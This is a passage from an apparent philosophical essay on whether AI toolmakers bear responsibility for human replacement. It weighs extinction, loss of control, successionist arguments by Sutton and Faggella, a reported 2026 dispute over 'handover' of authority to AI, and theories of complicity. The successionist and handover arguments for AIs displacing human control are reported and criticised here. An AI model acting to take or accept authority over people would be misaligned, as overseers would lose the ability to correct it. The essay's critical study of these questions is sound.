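The first premise of the argument drawn from Joy's essay is that human replacement would be a grave loss, or at least something nobody may impose on everyone else. Some prominent computer scientists deny that it would be a grave loss. Part of the disagreement is over what "replacement" means, since the word covers four outcomes that harm different people.

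### Four outcomes

The most familiar form of replacement is violent extinction, in which machines kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the research group MIRI, calls this "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. A toolmaker who contributed to such an extinction would have helped to kill about eight billion people.

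People could also survive but lose control. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, predicts that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". The toolmaker may have sold an ordinary useful product, and its customers may be the ones who hand over control. The loss would also be uneven, since an engineer with valuable shares might live very well even without control.

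Humanity might instead die out gradually while machines carry on. The Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy describes a humane elite lowering the birth rate until most of humanity is gone. In Moravec's version, people can no longer afford the necessities of life, so even a gradual extinction could be brutal for individuals. Most toolmakers would die before the process finished. The moral hazard would then be at its most extreme, because their own expected loss, one cent in the earlier example, could fall to zero.

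In the fourth outcome, people merge with machines by adding to their brains and bodies or by leaving their bodies behind. Here the toolmaker resembles the inventor of a medical implant, and each customer can refuse. People are less free to refuse if they can't find work without the implant.

### The case for successors

Moravec's forecast did not turn him against robotics. Joy reports that Moravec expected robots to eventually succeed humanity, and thought people's main job in the meantime would be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries" through laws requiring robots to be "nice". The title of Moravec's earlier book, *Mind Children*, conveys the idea that machines are humanity's heirs, and parents don't usually see it as a defeat when their children outlive them.

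His forecast that robots will replace humans needs fewer assumptions than the consolation that they would be humanity's heirs. The northern mammals beat the marsupials partly because they had slightly better metabolisms, and robots could win in much the same way without feeling anything. They would be heirs only if they carried on something that people value, and being made by humans doesn't guarantee that.

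In Kurzweil's version, people become the machines themselves and gain something close to immortality, so they don't need heirs. That is attractive only if the same person survives the change. If Searle was right that robots could not be conscious, anyone who became fully machine would have died and left a convincing imitation. If Hillis was right that people would get used to the changes, that may explain why nobody would object, but people could still be lost in the process.

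Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta has given the fullest recent defence of succession. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. He is at least as clear a case of a toolmaker as Joy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
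2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain the most power, is the least certain. Professors do not run most countries, although the difference in intelligence between a professor and a president is tiny compared with the difference Sutton has in mind between AI and humans.

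The four steps also cover only what will happen, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He told Patel that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would complete the project. Plants, animals and humans reproduce without understanding how they work, but designers can understand a machine and change it deliberately. Sutton ranks this change among the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud of it. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as offspring or as strangers. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly bad, and that people who were here first should not feel entitled to have the future go their way.

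In this defence, Sutton treats intelligence as the essential part of being human, so in his view a more intelligent successor keeps what matters. He doesn't mention consciousness. His confidence seems to vary. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good", but he acknowledged to Patel that some forms of succession would be bad.

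Patel accepted the four steps but did not find the conclusion comforting. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis because they were family. He also said that someone living under a bad tsar should still ask what kind of revolution they would get. This seems right. Calling the machines our children settles very little, because parents worry about how their children turn out. Patel would at least want to raise these ones to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

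Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, sets a higher bar. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". "Subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, which would be hard to defend, since bacteria survive very well without having much moral value. But in Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, Faggella says successors should also be conscious, self-generating and able to discover new kinds of meaning and value. He warns that the race to build general AI is moving recklessly.

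So Faggella accepts replacement in principle but objects to how companies are pursuing it. The cosmologist Martin Rees stated a similar condition in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious.

### What would be lost

Violent replacement would kill people who want to go on living, and who have children to raise and work to finish. A better successor wouldn't make up for their deaths, just as a murderer can't excuse the crime by pointing to a happier person who has moved into the victim's house. This objection would apply equally if the victims were intelligent aliens. It applies fully to violent extinction and to Moravec's squeeze, but not to a peaceful decline in births or a merger that people freely choose.

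Losing control would damage people's plans in another way, because a person might keep every comfort and still find that nothing they did mattered much. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who had Anthropic's model Claude optimise a computer-controlled run of the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never attempted a run of that game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. This gave Zhou the same unease as reading visions of a future in which benevolent machines do everything essential. A game record is trivial, but the worry applies to anything people do partly because someone has to do it.

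The loss of future generations is harder to assess. On one view, people who never exist have lost nothing, so a species that stops having children wrongs nobody. On another, the good lives they would have led count, and their absence would be an enormous loss. But anyone who takes the second view has to explain why the good lives of future machines don't count as well. If those lives count, and there could be trillions of them, the second view becomes an argument for replacement.

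One answer is to appeal to the living again, since many of their projects depend on later generations. Someone who plants an oak wood or spends a career keeping a language alive wants people to be walking in that wood or speaking that language in two hundred years. If the last humans died peacefully in 2150, those projects would have failed, even though the people who began them were already dead.

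Another argument is that humanity is worth keeping for itself, as a family or an old city can be, even if it isn't the best possible thing of its kind. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, appeals to parents who look into their children's eyes and want a future for them. Teslo admits to having little to say to people who welcome extinction. This shows the limit of attachment as an argument, because it can't create a feeling that the listener lacks. But we can still tell that listener that they would be destroying something other people love.

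The remaining doubt is about the successors themselves. If they have no experiences, a universe full of them might contain no happiness, no matter how much they built. Even if they do, their aims might be worthless, such as piling up resources for no further purpose. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar dispute the importance of experience. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a full member of society if they had a sense of justice and a conception of what makes a life good. They argue that a machine without feelings could have both and would then be a person, with claims of its own.

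If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, an unfeeling successor would not necessarily be worthless. But they also think that today's systems lack these capacities and that future ones will not develop them spontaneously, so somebody would most likely have to build them in. A toolmaker who simply makes AI more powerful therefore can't assume that a worthy successor will result.

### The charge of species bias

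Defenders of succession can reply that all this is prejudice. Someone who prefers humans merely because they are human may be making the same mistake as a racist who prefers people for their ancestry. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for this in his arguments about animals. Sutton was blunter when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," he told the author David A. Price. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the remark from Price's essay.

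Most of the case against replacement doesn't depend on people being biologically human. Killing people and ruining their plans would be just as wrong if they belonged to another species, and there would be the same doubt about whether a successor had worthwhile experiences or aims. Only the argument from attachment is really open to the charge that preferring humans is like racism. Even there, the comparison counts against replacement, because someone who believes that two peoples are equal doesn't conclude that one may take the other's place. Equal standing would give humans and machines the same claim to live beside each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that artificial persons are possible, and think the question then is how two very different kinds of person should live together.

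The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the attachment in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that people can side with humanity without believing that the universe ranks it first, because they are human and have to judge from somewhere. This is fair, but such favouritism has limits. Parents may favour their own children but may not enslave the neighbours' children for their benefit. Sutton likewise thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

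This is the most convincing form of the charge. If conscious machines existed, keeping them permanently in servitude might be a serious wrong, and "they aren't human" would be a poor excuse. But it doesn't follow that anyone has to make such machines. Deciding not to build them wrongs nobody, since they don't yet exist, and a toolmaker who thinks their treatment would raise terrible problems has a further reason to hesitate.

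### Who gets to choose

Even if Faggella's conditions held and the successors were conscious, wise and better than humanity in every way, a small number of people would still have made the choice for everyone. The writer Jasmine Sun, as summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, points out that very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs can decide matters for a whole civilisation. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of acting without the people's consent while professing support for democracy.

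Sutton answered this by telling Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. This is accurate, but it is not a justification. Many people object to nuclear arsenals because a few officials could kill them without asking.

A decision that cannot be undone needs more agreement than one that can. Nobody voted on the steam engine or the printing press, but people who disliked what steam engines did to their towns could pass laws about chimneys and working hours, and their grandchildren could change those laws. After replacement, there might be no people left to change anything, or none with the power to do so. It is hard to say how much agreement replacement would need. A product launch is plainly not enough, but unanimous consent is too strict. Requiring it for every new technology would stop all of them, and it would be unfair, since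 one person's veto could deprive a sick stranger of a cure.

Sutton himself ended up close to this position. He told Patel it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". A merger that each person chooses might meet that standard, but violent extinction or a handover arranged by a few companies would not. The standard is also hard to reconcile with his four steps, since people can't really volunteer for something that will happen whatever they say.

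### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about an outcome in which humans survive but machines are in control. Both supporters and critics call this "handover". Teslo distinguishes its supporters, who want humanity to live on, from "successionists", who would accept humanity's disappearance. As an example of the first group, Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it was godlike and fully aligned, meaning that it had the right values.

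In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the force that drives society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said insiders share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he detested that sense of inevitability. He also said that people who held the view five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

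On 25 November, Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. According to Mills, he and others reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars.

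Mills contrasted these views with those of rival executives, who had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

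Amodei replied the same day. He denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI, Castro reports, and called the suggestion "absurd". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured letting AI do many such tasks, with limits where this threatened severe job losses or let AI build its own successors without adequate supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him accusing rival executives, again without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

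Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. He pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. The closest thing he found to a contrary statement was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and found that other leaders at Anthropic had stated such support much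 more openly.

On the public evidence, Amodei seems sincere in rejecting government by AI. His distinction between using AI and being ruled by it is less secure, because the drift into dependence that troubled Joy happens one task at a time, through choices like letting a machine drive a car, without anyone deciding to be governed. Amodei's limits are meant to prevent this, but they would have to withstand pressure from competitors who are automating the same work. His rivals face the same difficulty. Mowshowitz thinks no lab has a better plan than handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

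### If replacement is not bad in itself

If Sutton is right and the end of the human species is not in itself a loss, one version of the toolmaker argument fails. In that version, it is wrong to make any tool that leads towards a world without humans, even if the change is peaceful. Someone who helped people merge with machines by choice, over many generations, might have nothing to justify.

A toolmaker whose work makes violent extinction more likely would still be responsible for the deaths. So would one whose work makes Moravec's squeeze more likely, unless governments support the people who would otherwise starve. The argument from consent also still applies, even if nobody dies early, because a few engineers and executives would need the right to choose on behalf of everyone else, however good the successor is.

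Another version of this concern requires no attachment to human beings, and it should trouble believers in succession most. If worthy successors would be wonderful, then replacing humanity with unworthy ones would waste the opportunity, perhaps permanently. A toolmaker doesn't control what others build, so a tool that speeds up the race may make an unworthy successor more likely. Faggella's complaint about recklessness fits this version.

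Belief in worthy successors can also make a toolmaker's moral hazard worse. Someone who counts the happiness of trillions of future machines as a benefit in the earlier calculation can justify almost any risk to people alive today. The machines don't exist yet, so they can't confirm the figure, and the person who supplies it may be paid to build them.

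## Enabling: how a tool is tied to what others build with it

Toolmakers can accept that human replacement would be terrible and still say it has nothing to do with them. They can argue that tools are neutral and that anyone who builds something dangerous with one is to blame for it. This defence, which is better than it first sounds, denies the fourth premise of the argument drawn from Joy's essay.

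### The neutral-tool defence

People who use a knife decide whether to slice bread with it or, occasionally, to kill. They also know what they are planning, which the knife maker usually doesn't. If knife makers had to answer for every stabbing, there would soon be no knives for sale, and every murderer could blame the maker.

Scientists have their own version, in which finding things out is always permissible and only the people who apply the findings are responsible for what follows. Koepsell (2009) calls this view a "firewall" and attacks it in *On Genies and Bottles*. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that moral rules could restrain science in any case. Ehni (2008) explains in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* that Luhmann described science as a system that sorts statements into true and false. Luhmann expected it to produce every truth eventually, however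 unwelcome, because researchers can get around a ban too easily.

The law has a similar principle. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that when one person creates a situation and another exploits it through a "free, deliberate, and informed" act, that act normally relieves the first person of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the principle, discusses the case of Kennedy, who supplied heroin to a man who injected it himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death because the man had made his own informed decision to inject the drug.

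Honoré defended the principle on the ground that people need some outcomes to be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a student who passes an exam. The student would not have passed without parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant, but if the result belonged equally to all of them, it would no longer be the student's achievement. The same goes for crimes. The principle also matches how people ordinarily talk. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers concludes from psychological experiments that Hart and Honoré were right about the weight people give to choice when they pick out a cause. But even when a murderer is the cause of a death, other people can also be at fault.

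### A knife, a murder and a recipe

Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer, who stabs someone with it a year later. Hardly anyone would blame the shopkeeper, and the neutral-tool defence explains why.

Now suppose the customer tells the shopkeeper that he is going to kill his brother, and the shopkeeper sells him the knife anyway. The murder is just as free, deliberate and informed as before. If another person's free choice always ended responsibility, the shopkeeper would bear none, which is absurd. Lawyers avoid this result with separate rules for accomplices. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, who defended Hart and Honoré's principle, wrote that the last person to choose freely bears responsibility "along with his accomplices". So the principle determines who caused the death but not who shares the blame, and the neutral-tool defence works only if it determines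 both.

Only the shopkeeper's knowledge changed between the two sales. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a rule that takes account of this. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he thought a later act, even a voluntary one, is less likely to break the causal link between an earlier act and the harm if that later act was foreseeable. He also thought it mattered how much pressure the earlier person had put on the later one. In the English case of Wallace, a woman poured acid over her former lover. His pain and injuries proved untreatable, and he eventually requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge decided that these later choices had broken the causal link. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the question to a jury, which did not find that she had caused the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* sides with the Court of Appeal because she had given him an overwhelming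 reason to die.

Feinberg's point about pushing partly helps toolmakers, because a knife gives nobody a reason to kill. It helps AI developers less, because when one lab releases a method that makes models much better, its competitors have a strong commercial reason to adopt it. The lab has then supplied some of the motive as well as the means.

Publishing a recipe for a pathogen is harder to judge. Ehni imagines a scientist doing basic research on cells who publishes a detailed technique for making a bacterium more harmful, which somebody uses in an attack a few months later. Ehni compares the scientist to a person who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or explains how to make stones, without telling anyone to throw them. That person is negligent if they should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw through windows, though Ehni considers the degree of responsibility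 low.

The example of stones and windows makes the case look milder than it is. Like the innocent shopkeeper, the scientist doesn't know which reader is dangerous. But suppose that one person in a million is murderous and competent enough to act on it. A million knife sales would then lead to perhaps one death, while a million readers of the recipe might lead to a million deaths, and even a small share of the blame for that many deaths is a great deal of blame. Ehni holds a similar view, that even a low degree of responsibility for a fatal outcome can be the basis of strict duties.

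### Causing, enabling and complicity

Here, a person causes harm when it follows from their act without another person's free choice in between. A person enables harm by giving someone else the means or the opportunity to do it. A person is complicit when they share the blame for someone else's wrong because they contributed to it. Both shopkeepers enabled a murder, but only the one who had heard the announcement was complicit.

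Philosophers disagree about what makes an enabler an accomplice. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's action are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircrew took part that the city would have burned without any particular one of them. By this standard, an engineer at a frontier lab that openly aims at superintelligence is accountable for what comes of it, but a stranger whose free software the lab happens to use is not, because the stranger never joined the effort.

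Kutz's test is good at catching people who hide in a crowd, but it misses the second shopkeeper, who has no part in the murderer's plan and may even hope that it fails. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade complicity by several factors instead. The summary *What is complicity?* gives their formula, which in words is

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

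Responsibility depends on things like what the person knew and how freely they acted. Contribution depends partly on how close the person was to the harm, so firing the rifle in an assassination counts for more than obtaining it. A toolmaker who wants no harm to come of the work shares no purpose with those who cause it, so only the first half of the formula applies, unless the toolmaker was wholly ignorant or contributed nothing, in which case neither half does.

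Human replacement is about as bad as an outcome can be, so a small contribution to it doesn't make the blame negligible. This also makes the formula hard to trust, because changing the figure for contribution by a few decimal places could decide whether Joy was complicit in extinction for writing vi. The formula is more useful as a checklist of what to consider than as a way to calculate blame.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be wrong in itself and yet the right thing to do, if nothing else would achieve some greater good. They draw on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, where doctors may be able to reach patients only by dealing with the people who are hurting them. Someone who joins a reckless AI lab to make it less reckless can make a similar argument, provided that joining is the only way to do that and that it works.

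Complicity is harder to establish when the harm is human replacement, because an accomplice needs a wrongdoer. The murderer in the shop meant to kill, but the people who build a disastrous machine might only want to cure cancer and get rich. Even then, a toolmaker could be complicit in their recklessness, just as someone who hands car keys to a drunk is complicit in the drunk's recklessness even if the drunk only wants to get home.

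### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Most toolmakers would say that they never intended any harm. The doctrine of double effect gives this reply its most careful form. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought private individuals must never intend to kill but may defend themselves, even if the attacker dies, because they intend only to save their own lives. In its modern version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

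1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), explains the doctrine with the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. She can avoid the children on a crossing only by swerving towards a pedestrian. The doctrine permits her to swerve because hitting him is not part of her plan and she would be glad to miss him. It would not permit her to swerve towards him to save a dog, because the fourth condition would not be met.

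Uniacke then asks whether dual-use research, which can serve both good and seriously harmful ends, fits the same pattern. It fits only loosely, because the driver is nearly certain to hit the pedestrian and will do it herself, whereas a researcher can seldom tell how likely misuse is, and someone else has to commit it. Her closest comparison is a bartender, who can be almost sure that, despite taking care, they will one day serve a customer who drives home drunk and may kill somebody. She concludes that people are responsible for what another person does if they can reasonably foresee it and they supply the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that they must weigh the harm before acting and be able to justify themselves afterwards. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent it.

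The engineer in the earlier example, who published a cheaper way to train AI models, easily meets the first three conditions of double effect. Her defence then depends on whether her method does enough good to make up for the danger, and her innocent intentions have no bearing on that.

Uniacke's two conditions cover a great many people. A driving instructor can foresee that some pupils will one day drive drunk, and has taught them to drive. Uniacke could reply that the instructor is easily justified, since most pupils drive safely and untaught drivers would be far worse. That is fair, but then being responsible in her sense may amount to very little. Her conditions identify who owes a justification but not how strong it must be, and whoever wrote the pathogen recipe needs a much stronger one than the instructor does.

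### Two stricter views of what scientists owe

Koepsell asks more of scientists. He thinks they share the blame for catastrophic technologies and should sometimes refuse to investigate a subject at all. His main example is smallpox, which infects only humans and had disappeared from nature by 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples. When the World Health Organization and others debated destroying them, some scientists argued for keeping the virus for research, and the decision was delayed. Koepsell cites evidence, including statements by Boris Yeltsin, that the Soviet Union turned its stock into a weapon and that samples left the official store. In 1999 the two countries again came close to destroying the virus, and scientists again objected. American researchers then gave monkeys massive doses to find an animal that could stand in for human patients. Nearly all the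 monkeys died without human-like symptoms, but a couple responded much as humans do, and supporters cited this as a reason to keep the stocks. Koepsell finds the reasoning circular, because the research protects people from a threat that exists only because scientists and governments kept the virus.

His other case is mousepox. Australian scientists put a mouse gene into the virus and found that it now killed vaccinated mice, which suggested a way to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Koepsell says they decided to see what would happen. But in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, the philosopher Seumas Miller says they were trying to make a treatment that would sterilise mice, to control Australia's periodic mouse plagues. Miller's account makes the case less damning and the scientists' position more like that of most toolmakers.

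Koepsell offers a rough rule for research that poses a large general risk. A scientist may go ahead if

*L* + *P* > *R*,

where *L* is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the thing, *P* is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and *R* is the risk. He tries it on ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. With *L* at 99, *P* at 0 and *R* at 100, the research fails by one point. Smallpox research fails too, with 70 + 10 against 90.

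The rule goes wrong when others are very likely to make the discovery. Take a project with a risk of 90, no benefit whatever and a 95 per cent likelihood that someone else will do it anyway. It passes, since 95 is more than 90. Koepsell wrote the article partly to attack the excuse that somebody will do it eventually, yet a high enough *L* satisfies his own rule without any help from *P*. (Whether that excuse is ever a good one is a separate question, about replaceability.)

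The smallpox case is also weaker than it looks. Governments made the decision, and scientists only advised them. The Americans also could not be sure that the Soviet Union would destroy all its stocks of the virus. If it was cheating, as Koepsell believes, an American laboratory without the virus might have been less able to develop a defence. He is still right that advisers can be at fault for bad advice, and that they share responsibility for decisions they argued for.

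John Forge, also in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, bases scientists' responsibility on their job. A railway guard who lets a train leave with a door open is to blame for what follows, but a passenger who failed to notice the door is not, because safety is the guard's responsibility. Forge thinks scientists have a similar responsibility because science affects everyone. In his view, they are responsible for what they foresaw and what they should have foreseen, which goes well beyond what they intended.

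Forge gives scientists two tiers of duties. They must not do research that can have harmful outcomes unless they can justify it, and they are encouraged, but not obliged, to do research that prevents harm. For dual-use work, Forge thinks they should treat the harmful use as the main purpose and continue only if preventing harm justifies the project. If some risk of harmful use remains, they should share the results with trusted colleagues instead of publishing them in an open journal.

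Forge's rule is clear, but it would rule out too much. Under the earlier calculation, a tool was acceptable if its benefits, of any kind, outweighed the expected loss. Forge would first ask whether those benefits prevented harm. Cheaper medicine would count, but music, convenience and ordinary prosperity would not, however much of them there was. The rule is also easy to evade. Prosperity prevents hunger, and almost any AI method might help someone design a drug, so a toolmaker could redescribe most projects as harm prevention.

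Forge defines the bad use of a dual-use item as its use in weapons, and thinks a broader definition would be more controversial. His definition doesn't cover a system that isn't a weapon, such as an AI that takes over an economy because people keep giving it more to do. Miller's account would leave out this case too, because he requires a malicious second user and so excludes accidents such as Chernobyl. Someone worried about human replacement has to extend both accounts to cover careless and well-meaning users. That seems reasonable, since good intentions would not make the people harmed any better off.

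### Many hands

Hundreds of people may work on a single AI model. They train it on chips that thousands of others designed, with methods from decades of academic papers. If the model does something terrible, nearly all of these people could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without them. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems answerable for it.

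Miller's solution starts from joint action, in which several people act together for an end that none of them could reach alone. In large organisations, joint actions combine into larger ones. A mortar squad destroys the enemy's guns, pilots attack from the air and infantry take the ground, and together these make up the single action of defeating the enemy. Science has the same structure, with knowledge as the goal. People who act jointly are also jointly responsible, and each person's blame does not shrink just because more people share it. If five men each stab a sixth and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him.

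Toolmakers are rarely like the five men. Miller thinks that people who make tiny contributions to a vast project over many years, such as the scientists who mapped the human genome, may have only a minimal share of responsibility for the outcome. Later decisions by others can reduce that share further, though not necessarily to nothing. He allows that they may have no responsibility if the outcome is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices.

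That exemption fits Joy's worry about his own tools in 2000 almost exactly, but it would also fit thousands of other people. In the earlier example of ten thousand makers whose tiny risks added up to an expected loss of $820 billion, each maker could claim Miller's exemption, and nobody would be responsible for any of the loss. Miller therefore has a good answer to the problem of many hands for people working as a team, but not for strangers.

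Miller has a better argument about the strangers. He says people can be jointly responsible for failing to take precautions even if they are not responsible for the harm itself, and he thinks many dual-use cases are of this kind. He also holds that scientists share a duty not to give others the means to do great harm. They could act on it through training, licences for dangerous equipment and limits on what they publish. But a company that holds back while its rivals go ahead will lose business, so the people who should take precautions have a reason to wait for others. Ehni would shift as much of this work as possible from individual scientists to institutions set up for it. This makes sense where such institutions exist, but elsewhere an engineer who accepts everything Miller says may still not know what to do.

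### Four tests

None of these accounts separates vi from a pathogen recipe very precisely, but together they suggest what to consider. A tool is tied more closely to a dangerous product if it is specific to that product and near it in the chain of events. The tie is easier to justify if the tool does a lot of good in other ways. The remaining test, control, affects what the maker owes after release, because people who can still prevent misuse are more to blame if they don't.

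The fair time to apply the test of control is just before release, because it can mislead if applied later. A company that lets anyone download a powerful model can't take it back, and might then argue that it has no power over what people do with it, even though it had complete control before release and chose to give it up.

| Tool | Specific to advanced AI | Closeness to the product | Other good it does | Control the maker keeps |
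|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Unix | Hardly at all | Very distant | Enormous | Little |
| Backpropagation | To neural networks in general | Distant at first, now direct | Very large | None after publication |
| AI chips | More with each generation | Close | Large | Considerable until sale |
| Free training software | To neural networks in general | Close | Large | Little |
| Pretraining research | Yes | Very close | Large, mostly through the same models | Considerable if secret, none if published |
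| Training from human feedback | Mostly | Very close | Large, including some safety | The same |

Joy's work on Unix needed no justification beyond the fact that people found it useful. Unix is an operating system that can help run a bank or a hospital, and it leads to superintelligence only in the sense that electricity does.

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. It works backwards from an error to calculate how much each value contributed to it, so that the program can correct them all a little. A paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It is now part of the training of every large language model, yet at the time such models were decades away. The method itself has hardly changed, but the rest of the chain has grown up around it. A researcher who improves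 it today is working much closer to the dangerous product than its inventors were. (How much they could have foreseen is a question of its own.)

Chips and software show why control over who uses a tool deserves a separate test. Both are close to the product, since nobody can train a large model without them. Graphics chips for video games were not specific to AI, but chips designed to train huge models largely are, so their designers can't defend them by citing games. Because a chip is a physical object with a buyer, its maker can refuse a customer and governments can restrict exports. Programmers who give away training software can't control who uses it, although a student learning the subject may benefit from it as much as a frontier lab does.

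Of the tools in the table, pretraining research is tied most closely to what others build with it. It makes general-purpose models more capable, and turning a better method into a better model takes little more than money and computers. Its benefits are real but come mostly through the same models, so they can't be separated from the danger. Labs can keep control of their findings by keeping them secret, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed that labs already believe some findings could speed up everyone else. A pretraining researcher therefore needs a far better justification than Joy did for vi, and should expect to be asked for it.

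### When the tool is for safety

The last row in the table, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the hardest. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second program to predict those preferences, then adjust the model so that its answers score well. Researchers worked on RLHF partly as a safety method, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't write down as a rule. It also made products much better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger without the training.

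The designer Andy Matuschak (2023) writes in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, an essay on his own work, that RLHF was meant to align models with human preferences but "also unlocked much more capable models". He calls the usual division between safety and capabilities research misleading.

Double effect doesn't help much here, because it requires the good and bad effects to be separate. Doing what people ask makes a model both safer and more useful, so a safety researcher can't honestly count the safety as intended and dismiss the usefulness as a side effect. The better products attracted customers and investors, and both plausibly sped up the race, though nobody can say by how much. But companies might well have released capable models without RLHF, and those would have been worse behaved. Calling the work safety research therefore doesn't justify it. The researcher has to show that the method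 does more to make models controllable than to speed up the arrival of models that people can't control, and for RLHF that is still unclear.

### One inventor's reckoning

Matuschak designs new kinds of software interface, funded by many small contributions, and does not train large models. After GPT-4 was released in 2023, he had ideas for reading tools that would use a language model, and he wanted to know whether he could build them with a clear conscience. By the four tests he had little to worry about, because a reading tool is not specific to anything dangerous, it is downstream of the models, and he could withdraw it.

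His friends in San Francisco told him much the same, and one said he was "just not that important". He thought this was basically right about his direct effect but left out his influence. Young designers copy him, and he relies on other people to turn his prototypes into products. A start-up that used his idea would not share his scruples, and its investors would put more money into AI. This is a useful correction to the four tests, which cover only the tool itself, because a harmless tool can still draw people and money into a dangerous field.

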